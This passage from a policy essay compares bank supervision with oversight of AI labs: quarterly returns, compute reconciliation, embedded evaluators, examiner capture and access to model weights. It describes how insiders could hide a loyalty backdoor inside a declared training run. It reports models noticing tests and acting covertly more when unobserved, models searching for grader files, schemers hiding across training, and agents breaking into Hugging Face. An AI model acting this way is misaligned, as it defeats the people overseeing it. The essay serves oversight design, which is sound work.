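| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

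Recent ratings did slightly better than the model, but ratings more than two quarters old did much worse. The 1998 article similarly found that ratings became noticeably less useful starting in the second or third quarter after examiners assigned them.

The result doesn't mean that reports can replace examiners. Examiners often make a bank admit to losses, which then appear in its next call report, so the model partly relied on examiners' work. Examiners also never meant their ratings to forecast failure, since they give a bank a 5 in the hope of getting it repaired. Cole and Gunther wrote that the model needed 50 to 100 failures to learn from, and only 11 US banks failed in 1994.

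Supervisors have since used such models mostly to decide where to send examiners. *Early warning models for bank supervision*, a 2003 article from the Chicago Fed, describes how they use the output to examine a weakening bank sooner or to assign more experienced staff to the examination. The models predict best over short periods. A chapter of the FDIC's history of the 1980s banking crisis explains why it is hard to tell many years ahead which banks will fail.

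An overseer of AI labs could not build a comparable statistical model, because there is no record of a few hundred AI disasters to estimate it from. But the finding about stale ratings probably applies more strongly to AI labs than to banks. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and a test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An overseer who examined Anthropic once a year could have spent months relying on findings about a model that the company had already replaced.

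### A quarterly return for AI labs

A useful regular report from an AI lab would consist of figures that a supervisor can add up, compare between labs and check against someone else's records. Seven fields would cover most of what the supervisor needs between visits.

| Field | What the lab would state | Outside record |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by use | Hours that its chips spent on training, serving users, experiments and standing idle | Good: cloud bills, chip sales, electricity meters |
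| Training runs | Dates, size, starting checkpoint, purpose and responsible employee for each run | Partial: a cloud company's usage records |
| Unreleased models | Every model above a set size that the lab holds but has not released | None, though a large run with no matching model is a clue |
| Internal deployment | Which models work inside the lab, on what tasks and with what permissions | Very little |
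| Evaluation results | All scores on a fixed list of tests, including bad ones | Good, if an outsider can repeat the test |
| Monitoring coverage | Share of AI agents' actions that software checks, and share that a person reviews | None |
| Incidents | Each serious case of a model acting against instructions or leaving its test environment | Good if it affected an outsider, otherwise none |

Compute is the easiest to check because chips are physical objects that someone has to sell, house and supply with electricity. Training runs are harder to check because they have no counterparty. A bank's borrower has his own copy of the loan contract, but a lab can train a model without anyone outside the lab, even its cloud company, knowing what it was for.

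Unreleased models and internal use matter because a model can do harm before its public release, for instance if someone steals it or if it misbehaves while working on the lab's own systems. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, January 2025) called on labs to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and to give outsiders some assurance about non-public models. Labs can supply such information, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they volunteered for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. But an overseer would need the figures every quarter, even from labs that preferred not to take part.

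The overseer would have to specify which evaluations to run and the conditions for each. A model can score a lot higher with more attempts, better tools or a more helpful prompt, so a lab that wanted to look safe could withhold these to keep the score low. An outside evaluator with access to the same version of the model could repeat a sample of the tests.

Monitoring coverage needs even more caution. A lab might truthfully report that its software checks every action its agents take, even if the software misses the ones that matter. METR lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside a lab, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, and found several new weaknesses each time. A high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring works, but coverage is still worth reporting because a fall from 95% to 60%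 would be a good reason to visit.

An incident that involves an outside party resembles a bank transaction in that the other party can have its own record of it. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the OpenAI agents' break-in, and the edits to the German wiki gave researchers evidence outside OpenAI's control. An agent that deletes files inside its own lab leaves no such outside evidence. The return would have to define an incident precisely enough that a lab could not avoid reporting one by calling it a test result.

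A senior officer and at least two directors should sign the return, as at a bank. In the test case, the signing officer might be the executive to whom the model is secretly loyal. The directors' signatures would help only a little, since the directors would rely on what the staff told them. Graded penalties would be worth copying, because labs will make honest mistakes with an unfamiliar form. The top tier would need a limit higher than $1 million a day, which is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

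### The Commerce Department's plan and METR's list

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing the most powerful models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reporting quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify the bureau if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations within six months. The same duty would apply to anyone acquiring a computing cluster whose internal network exceeded a set speed and whose theoretical maximum exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster just over that threshold could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in less than 12 days.

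The notice would be short. The bureau would reply with questions about the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities. The company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

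The plan had one advantage over the call report, in which a bank reports what it held on the last day of the quarter: a lab would have had to disclose a large training run before it began. The plan also defined training broadly, including the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. But it didn't require a company to account for all its computing, so officials would have had no total to check the runs against, and a lab could have left any number of smaller runs out of its notices. The plan also didn't list internal deployment or incidents among the required topics, although the bureau could have asked about them under a general heading for safety and national security.

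The rule depended on an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department issued a final rule. The legal authority for the rule came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Congress has to renew periodically. The act lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but only for the act's purposes, such as studying whether American industry can support the country's defence. A later president could try to revive the plan under the same act, but a company could argue in court that general AI safety has too little to do with defence production.

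METR, which had sent the bureau suggestions on testing and security, published its own preliminary list in June 2025, titled *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* The bureau wanted to know who was building large models and what the government should do about them, while METR wanted outsiders to be able to judge the risk. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR warned that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks and could expose commercial secrets. It suggested that some information go only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

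The first problem has a partial answer in banking. A bank that never counted its overdue loans can't leave that line of its report blank, and a lab should have to run the listed tests whether or not it wants the results. The second problem is harder. Cole and Gunther could check the examiners' work because call reports are public, but rivals might be able to infer from a lab's quarterly compute figures when to expect its next model. The Commerce plan would have kept everything confidential. Publishing the totals a year late would probably do labs little harm and would let outsiders test whether the overseer was using the figures well.

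### Making the chip-hours add up

The nearest thing to a balance sheet in an AI lab is its supply of computing. A known number of chips can work only a known number of hours, and the uses that the lab declares should add up to that total. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for a 90-day quarter:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours

The lab declares 120 million chip-hours for training, 70 million for serving users and 15 million for experiments. That makes 205 million, which leaves 11 million, or about 5%, unexplained. To see whether this matters, the overseer can convert it into operations. Assume that each chip manages 4×10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, roughly 40% of the advertised speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that many labs bought in 2023 and 2024:

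11 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ operations = about 1.6×10²⁵ operations

The EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because it presumes they could pose risks across the bloc. The missing 5% is therefore enough to train a model of that class in secret. The Commerce proposal would not have required notice of such a run, because its threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

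Chips break down, wait for data and stand idle between jobs, so a 5% gap would not be surprising and may be innocent. The overseer could require a separate line for idle time and check it against the electricity bill, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. But that comparison is rough, and extra cooling in a hot summer could hide a gap of this size. A better test would be to pick a past hour, as the Comptroller may pick a past day, and ask both the lab and its cloud company which chips were working.

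The lab could also hide the gap by adding the missing 11 million hours to the 70 million it reports for serving users. The overseer could roughly estimate from customers' bills how much the lab had really served, but the computing needed for each answer varies widely between models, so an exaggeration of 16% might go unnoticed. The calculation also depends on the starting figure of 100,000 chips. If the lab has rented another 5,000 from a company the overseer doesn't know about, the accounts will balance without them.

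Reconciliation is therefore good at finding a large secret project, especially one that many people have to hide in several sets of records, but poor at finding small ones. Engineers who wanted to alter an existing model might need 1,000 chips for a day. That is 24,000 chip-hours, or about 0.01% of the quarter's total, which is too little to show up in any realistic accounting.

The three insiders in the test case might not need any extra computing. Their engineers could mix the examples that teach the hidden loyalty into the data for a training run that the lab has declared. The experiment with 250 malicious documents suggests that a simple backdoor might need few examples, though the flexible loyalty the insiders want could need many more. The run would use almost exactly the chips and hours that the lab reported, and every line of the return could be true. The examiner would still know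 the date of the run, the checkpoint it started from and the name of the employee responsible, and could start by asking that employee who chose the data.

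## Placing examiners inside the company

Examiners can ask that question only if the lab lets them in to talk to its staff. US supervisors keep a team assigned to each of the largest banks all year. Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting outside evaluators in their offices in autumn 2026, but each company chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI also limited what its evaluators could look into.

### How supervisors staff a large bank

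In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of about 15 to 20 people for each of the largest banking companies. Thomas Eisenbach and five colleagues at the New York Fed describe how these teams work in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015). A senior supervisor leads each team. Some members follow a line of business, such as trading, while others follow a type of risk, such as the chance that the bank runs short of cash. Specialists join them for particular examinations.

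The team spends much of its time between the year's planned targeted examinations reading the reports that the bank's managers write for one another. Some of the examinations are horizontal reviews, in which supervisors ask several banks the same questions at once so that a bank with unusually weak controls stands out. Supervisors from outside the team review its main conclusions, which makes it harder for a bank to get a lenient rating by building friendly relationships with the examiners it sees every day.

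More attention from supervisors does seem to make banks safer. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and the largest banks in each district get more of supervisors' time than similar banks in districts with larger ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the two groups. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they grew as fast and earned as much as the others.

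The agencies have nevertheless let staffing fall behind. The Federal Reserve reported in its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure that banking assets grew 37% from 2016 to 2022 while its supervision staff shrank by 3%. The 30% cut that Tarullo cites would leave about 350 people in the supervision division in Washington by the end of 2026, not counting the examiners at the twelve regional Reserve Banks, who do most of the work inside banks.

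Even a large team of examiners can miss an important part of a bank. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay. *The New York Times* reported that about 40 New York Fed examiners and 70 from the OCC worked at the bank, but none worked in the office that made the trades. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had planned to examine that office but never did, partly because it had lost the people who knew the office best in a 2011 reorganization.

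Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but they can't withhold the money from an examiner they dislike. The OCC charges national banks a fee that rises with their assets. The Federal Reserve is funded mainly by income from its investments. It also charges the largest banking companies for the cost of supervising them, but passes that money to the Treasury. But a bank can take its fees elsewhere by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC in 2007 for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it oversaw. Congress abolished that office in 2010.

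### Choices for an AI overseer

An overseer could keep people in a lab all year or send them in for a few weeks at a time. METR's three-week attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI were short visits. METR also helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, reading thousands of logs on laptops that the company supplied, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). Short visits suit narrow questions and give examiners less time to grow comfortable with their hosts.

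Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for keeping examiners inside the company. It points out that outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release, while the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has an interest here, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the attack is good evidence for its view, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test.

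The next choice is whether examiners may look at anything or only at agreed subjects. A bank's supervisors write their own plan and can change it when something worries them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more limited design, in which evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. This gives a small team a manageable job and the public a definite answer, but evaluators may never look into something the company made no claim about. In the test case, the lab has probably not published a claim that none of its executives has secretly trained a model to serve them.

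Whoever selects and pays the evaluators can influence what they find without giving any instructions. If a lab selects them, it can choose people who share its assumptions. If it pays them, they may worry about losing the next contract. Donor funding avoids the second problem, but donors can stop giving, and they have interests of their own. A public overseer could charge every large lab a levy, as the OCC does with banks, and assign evaluators from an approved list. The lab could object to an evaluator for good reason, such as a conflict of interest, but it wouldn't choose the replacement.

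AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar a lab from owning or governing its evaluators, having other significant business with them, or making their pay depend on what they find. Each lab should admit several organizations, give them the same access as its most privileged risk staff, and let them speak directly to its board. Evaluators would also need funding that continues after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run evaluation organizations that would benefit from these terms, but bank examiners already have most of them by law.

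### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was the first lab to place outside evaluators inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team has company computers and desks, and can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues on the risk assessment team. It compares the METR team to the examiners stationed in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require some redactions.

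Anthropic also named two evaluators with less access and narrower rights to publish: SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting firm that had announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its employees to use Claude. Under Anthropic's own rule, an evaluator should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has other business with the company, which the forum's conditions rule out.

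OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The questions are whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI used the models internally, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

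METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it accordingly. METR may set its own priorities within that run, and it has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar faults. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, as he writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

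| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Scope | Systems open to it | Payment and conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team can use | No payment; no shares in Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Named as an evaluator in October 2026 | Evaluation alongside METR and SecureBio | Less than METR has | Same rule on shares and dependence; large commercial partnership |
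| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developers' control | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods |
| METR at OpenAI | One assessment agreed, a second provisionally | One large training run, then monitoring | Samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | METR takes no money from AI companies; OpenAI's conflict rules |
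| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | OpenAI's conflict rules |

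On September 12, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access Transluce received is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees write to one another, and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all.

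OpenAI says it is giving outsiders some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that it chose them because they matter most for testing its main safety claims. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says the program meets its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the work, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it, but he concludes that the program falls short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

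He is right about the pledge. OpenAI could reasonably keep assessors away from systems that have nothing to do with safety. But an employee often learns of a problem by accident, from a message or a chance remark, and an assessor limited to a list of approved systems rarely will. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which puts some pressure on the company to agree. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

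These limits would matter in the test case. METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers a single training run. If the three insiders at a lab with the same terms taught the model its hidden loyalty in a smaller run a month later, METR would have no right to see the records. The executive might also have a say in which outside staff the lab admits and which requests it grants. Transluce's agreement offers some protection against this. A dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't settle it, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Six people with the broader access Anthropic grants could look at the smaller run, but they would need a reason to choose it over everything else in the company.

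### How examiners come to share a bank's views

Capture happens when examiners drift toward the views of the people they examine. Sometimes they drift because they hope the bank will offer them a job. Honest examiners can drift too, because they rely on the bank's staff to explain complicated business, spend more time with them than with their own agency, and gradually come to find their explanations reasonable.

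Congress has legislated mainly against the first cause. In 2002 the OCC's chief examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington retired and went to work for the bank. A Senate investigation reported in 2004 that he seemed to have acted more as the bank's advocate than as its regulator during a period when Riggs was helping Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, hide money. Congress responded with 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), which bars senior examiners from taking pay from a bank or its parent company for a year after leaving the job if they had broad, continuing responsibility for that bank for at least two months of their last year. Violators face a fine of up to $250,000 or a ban from banking of up to five years. The rule does not cover junior examiners or jobs at rival banks.

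The New York Fed found signs of the second cause among its own staff. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had done so little about the risks that led to the financial crisis. His team interviewed about two dozen people and found a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One examiner reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

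Jake Bernstein's *Inside the New York Fed* (ProPublica, 2014) describes the case of Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 as part of its attempt to change this. It placed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and dismissed her after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit. On the recordings, supervisors discuss a Goldman deal that troubled them and then raise it with the bank only mildly.

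Statistical evidence also suggests that job offers are not the main problem. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks don't choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. Where state examiners were more lenient, more banks went on to fail. The paper found no sign that the hope of industry jobs explained the leniency. State agencies seemed to care more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

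Supervisors therefore also rotate their staff. The OCC generally replaces the head examiner at a large bank after five years at most. But replacing examiners can lose knowledge of the bank, as the New York Fed found when its reorganization removed the people who understood JPMorgan's trading office. An AI overseer would lose knowledge even faster, since a lab may replace its models and tools several times in a year. Rotation would also require more qualified people than any evaluator has yet.

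A one-year employment bar is easier to copy, but it covers only people who leave the overseer for a lab. Evaluators also come from labs. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. An overseer that refused to hire such people would lose some of the best candidates, so it would make more sense to bar them from examining their former employer for a few years.

The study of federal and state examiners suggests another safeguard, having two organizations examine the same thing in turn. OpenAI has four assessors, but it gave them mostly different subjects, so nobody would notice if one of them were too lenient. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test, it can also check the first team's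 judgement.

### The dispute over METR

Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can remove it whenever it likes.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would have to decline an audit. Gyges also notes that METR received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that the program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR also accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models.

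METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. Its donors include several foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It discloses any conflict it can't remove. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, and that work could make Anthropic wary of what METR's staff learn.

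These rules cover direct payment, which is only part of the complaint. An outside investor in Anthropic can still support METR through a foundation, and a donation rule doesn't affect friendships. The free tokens are partly justified, because an examiner shouldn't have to pay to test the model under examination, just as a bank examiner doesn't pay to read a loan file. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, and a lab could take that benefit away.

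METR has not been deferential to Anthropic in its published work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's evidence far from adequate, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated at the outset that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes did not have employee-like access, and METR published the second report only three weeks after Anthropic announced that access. If capture comes from long familiarity, both reports came too early to show it.

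The complaint about size is harder to answer. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so a team of six takes up about a quarter of them, and teams of that size at five labs would need 30 people. Qualified people are scarce, and the labs can pay them much more than METR can. Money is not the immediate obstacle, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. Accenture could supply hundreds of people at short notice, but it has the commercial ties that METR avoids.

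The clearest difference from banking is that Anthropic can remove its evaluators. Expelling METR would embarrass the company, particularly while it is trying to sell shares to the public, and METR could say publicly that it had been expelled. That may be enough protection in ordinary times, but it is weakest when evaluators are about to find something more damaging to the company than expelling them, as in the test case. Amodei says governments should require this access by law. Such a law would need to let evaluators stay and keep their access to the lab's systems while a court or public agency hears the company's objections.

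## Examining model weights

An examiner at a lab can ask for the file that holds a model's weights. The file is complete and exact, but nobody can read it the way an examiner reads a ledger. Each ledger entry has a meaning of its own, such as a $10 million loan to a certain builder that falls due in March. A single weight, such as 0.0173, helps to compute answers about tax law, poetry and much else, and no weight on its own records whom the model would favour in a dispute.

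An examiner can find out what a model does in a particular case by running it, but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of just ten tokens. Deeper access gives the examiner better ways to choose which messages to try, and some ways to look for a disposition without having to provoke it.

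### What each level of access allows

Black-box access reveals almost none of a company's secrets, because its customers already have it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain why it is too little. An examiner who sees only good answers, however many, hasn't proved that the model can't fail. A company that learns the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The examiner also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

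Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for querying the system, treating it as the minimum any audit needs. Queries work on any kind of AI system, let an auditor test situations that have not arisen yet, and show how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage disappears if the model can tell a test from real use.

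Some models can tell when they are being tested, and an examiner may learn this from their raw reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Companies often show users only a summary. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both speculated in their reasoning that they were in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

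An examiner who can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it can measure how much the model's behavior changes when it considers that it might be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 model, counting how often it acted covertly. Removing passages about being in a test from its reasoning raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test, which leaves the model's reasoning unedited, would therefore have understated the problem by nearly half.

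Competitors could use a model's raw reasoning to train imitations, but they would need it in bulk. The bigger worry for an examiner is that readable reasoning may not last. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that much of what researchers know about models underperforming on purpose comes from reading their reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers toward models that do not reason in readable text.

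The next level is access to a version of the model without its safeguards, such as one that was never trained to refuse dangerous requests. An examiner can use it to see what the model can do, and whether safety training removed a tendency to deceive or only suppressed it. The public version's refusals hide both. The unguarded version need not reveal how the lab built the model, but it would be useful to criminals, so the lab has good reason to keep it on its own machines.

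Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a few harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An examiner can fine-tune a model to reveal abilities that questions alone don't reach. A company can offer fine-tuning remotely without sharing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. The examiner would work much faster with the lab's own training code and settings, but those are valuable secrets. The results also need careful interpretation, because the model may have learned the ability from the new examples. One check is to fine-tune an earlier checkpoint in the same way and see whether it needs many more examples.

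White-box access adds the activations, which are the numbers a model computes from its weights as it processes an input. A probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers, can detect information the model never writes down. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model showed awareness of being tested in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time and had unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to being in a test in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

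An examiner who has the weights can also calculate which change to a prompt would most push the model toward a bad answer. Prompts found this way often look like gibberish that nobody would think of typing. The method would be useful against a loyalty that only a password triggers, provided the examiner knows what the bad answer would look like.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what activations might add with a model that may be tailoring its answers to each user's politics. If no probe can recover the user's politics from the activations, the model almost certainly isn't doing so. This result is much stronger evidence than a set of fair answers. Probing would be harder to use in the test case, where a model secretly serves three insiders. Any model has to represent whom a document is about in order to process it, so the executive's name would be detectable in the activations of both a secretly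 loyal model and an honest one.

Someone who collects enough of certain activations may be able to reconstruct a model's weights, even if the lab never hands over the file. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the lab can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection.

The last level is access to checkpoints from across the training run. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why the finished model may not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and the examiner can't follow its reasoning. These conditions may not both have held throughout training. A bad tendency might be visible halfway through training but hidden by the end, in which case the halfway checkpoint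 would still show it.

Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this, and that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge outside an experiment. It argues that a plausible risk is reason enough to test, especially since the tests can run alongside training and need not delay a release. The lab could run a fixed set of tests on its own checkpoints and send the evaluator the results, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research considers direct access strictly more useful, because the evaluator can follow up on a strange answer.

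In the test case, direct access would be essential, because the two engineers might be the people who run the lab's tests. An examiner could test a series of checkpoints on the same disputes between directors. If the answers shifted toward the executive after one training run, the examiner would know to look for tampering around that time and could ask who worked on the run. The examiner could not make this comparison with the finished model alone. But the shift might have an innocent cause, and an examiner who didn't think to test disputes between directors would miss it.

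Outside evaluators had some of this access by late 2026, but had no right to it. Transluce can read raw reasoning at OpenAI, and METR can sample checkpoints from one training run. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed Apollo Research's work, and that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent a definite finding. In May, Apollo Research had proposed that outside evaluators should get any kind of access the lab's own evaluators used, unless the lab can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This would put the burden of proof on the lab, as the banking statutes put it on the bank.

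### Where the examiner works

A lab's best argument against deep access is that somebody might steal the model. The strength of that argument depends on where the model is kept during the examination.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | What the lab can see of the tests | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy held by the overseer | The overseer | Nothing | The whole model |
| A secure room at the lab | The lab | Possibly everything | What examiners can remember or smuggle out |
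| Remote queries in a sealed environment | An operator whom the hardware locks out | Only the agreed results | Whatever the permitted answers reveal |

A copy of the weights gives the overseer the most independence, because the lab can't watch the tests, swap the model or delete it. But the overseer would need a lot of hardware. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, ran on eight H100 chips in Anthropic's tests. A lab's newest model may need many more chips and may also require the lab's own software. Storing the copies would also make the overseer a bigger target for hackers.

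In a secure room, examiners can work freely with weights that never leave the lab. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, likewise argues that evaluators inside a company can see more when security is stronger.

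Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as a clever change to the training method. A lab can protect the bulk secrets by limiting how much data leaves its machines, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements for the short ones, because it can't make an examiner forget them. Labs already face this risk because they hire each other's researchers.

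The examiner also needs to keep its tests secret, but in a secure room the developer owns the computers and could log them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any workable arrangement has to protect both sides. The European Commission's power to turn off a lab's logging would partly solve this problem.

A sealed environment is meant to address all of these problems. The examiner's test program and the lab's model run together inside a machine that neither side can see into, and only the agreed results come out. Examiners could write and correct the program beforehand on a mock model provided by the lab. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who examine the security of remote evaluation, also look for safeguards that cover the evaluator as well as the model. The main drawback is that an examiner who notices something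 odd can investigate only in ways the interface permits. Casper and colleagues regard designing an interface that is both secure and flexible as an unsolved research problem.

The overseer could probably do most of an examination in a secure room, with a sealed environment for tests it wants to reuse. It would mainly need its own copy of the weights when it suspects that someone at the lab will alter or destroy the evidence, as the three insiders might.

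### Checking that the lab uses the model it showed

All of these arrangements begin with a file that the lab supplies, so the examiner also has to know whether it contains the model that customers and staff are using. The simplest tool is a cryptographic fingerprint. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a string of 32 bytes, and changing a single weight produces a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the lab gives the overseer a fingerprint whenever it saves a checkpoint, an examiner can later confirm that a file is the one the lab had on a given date.

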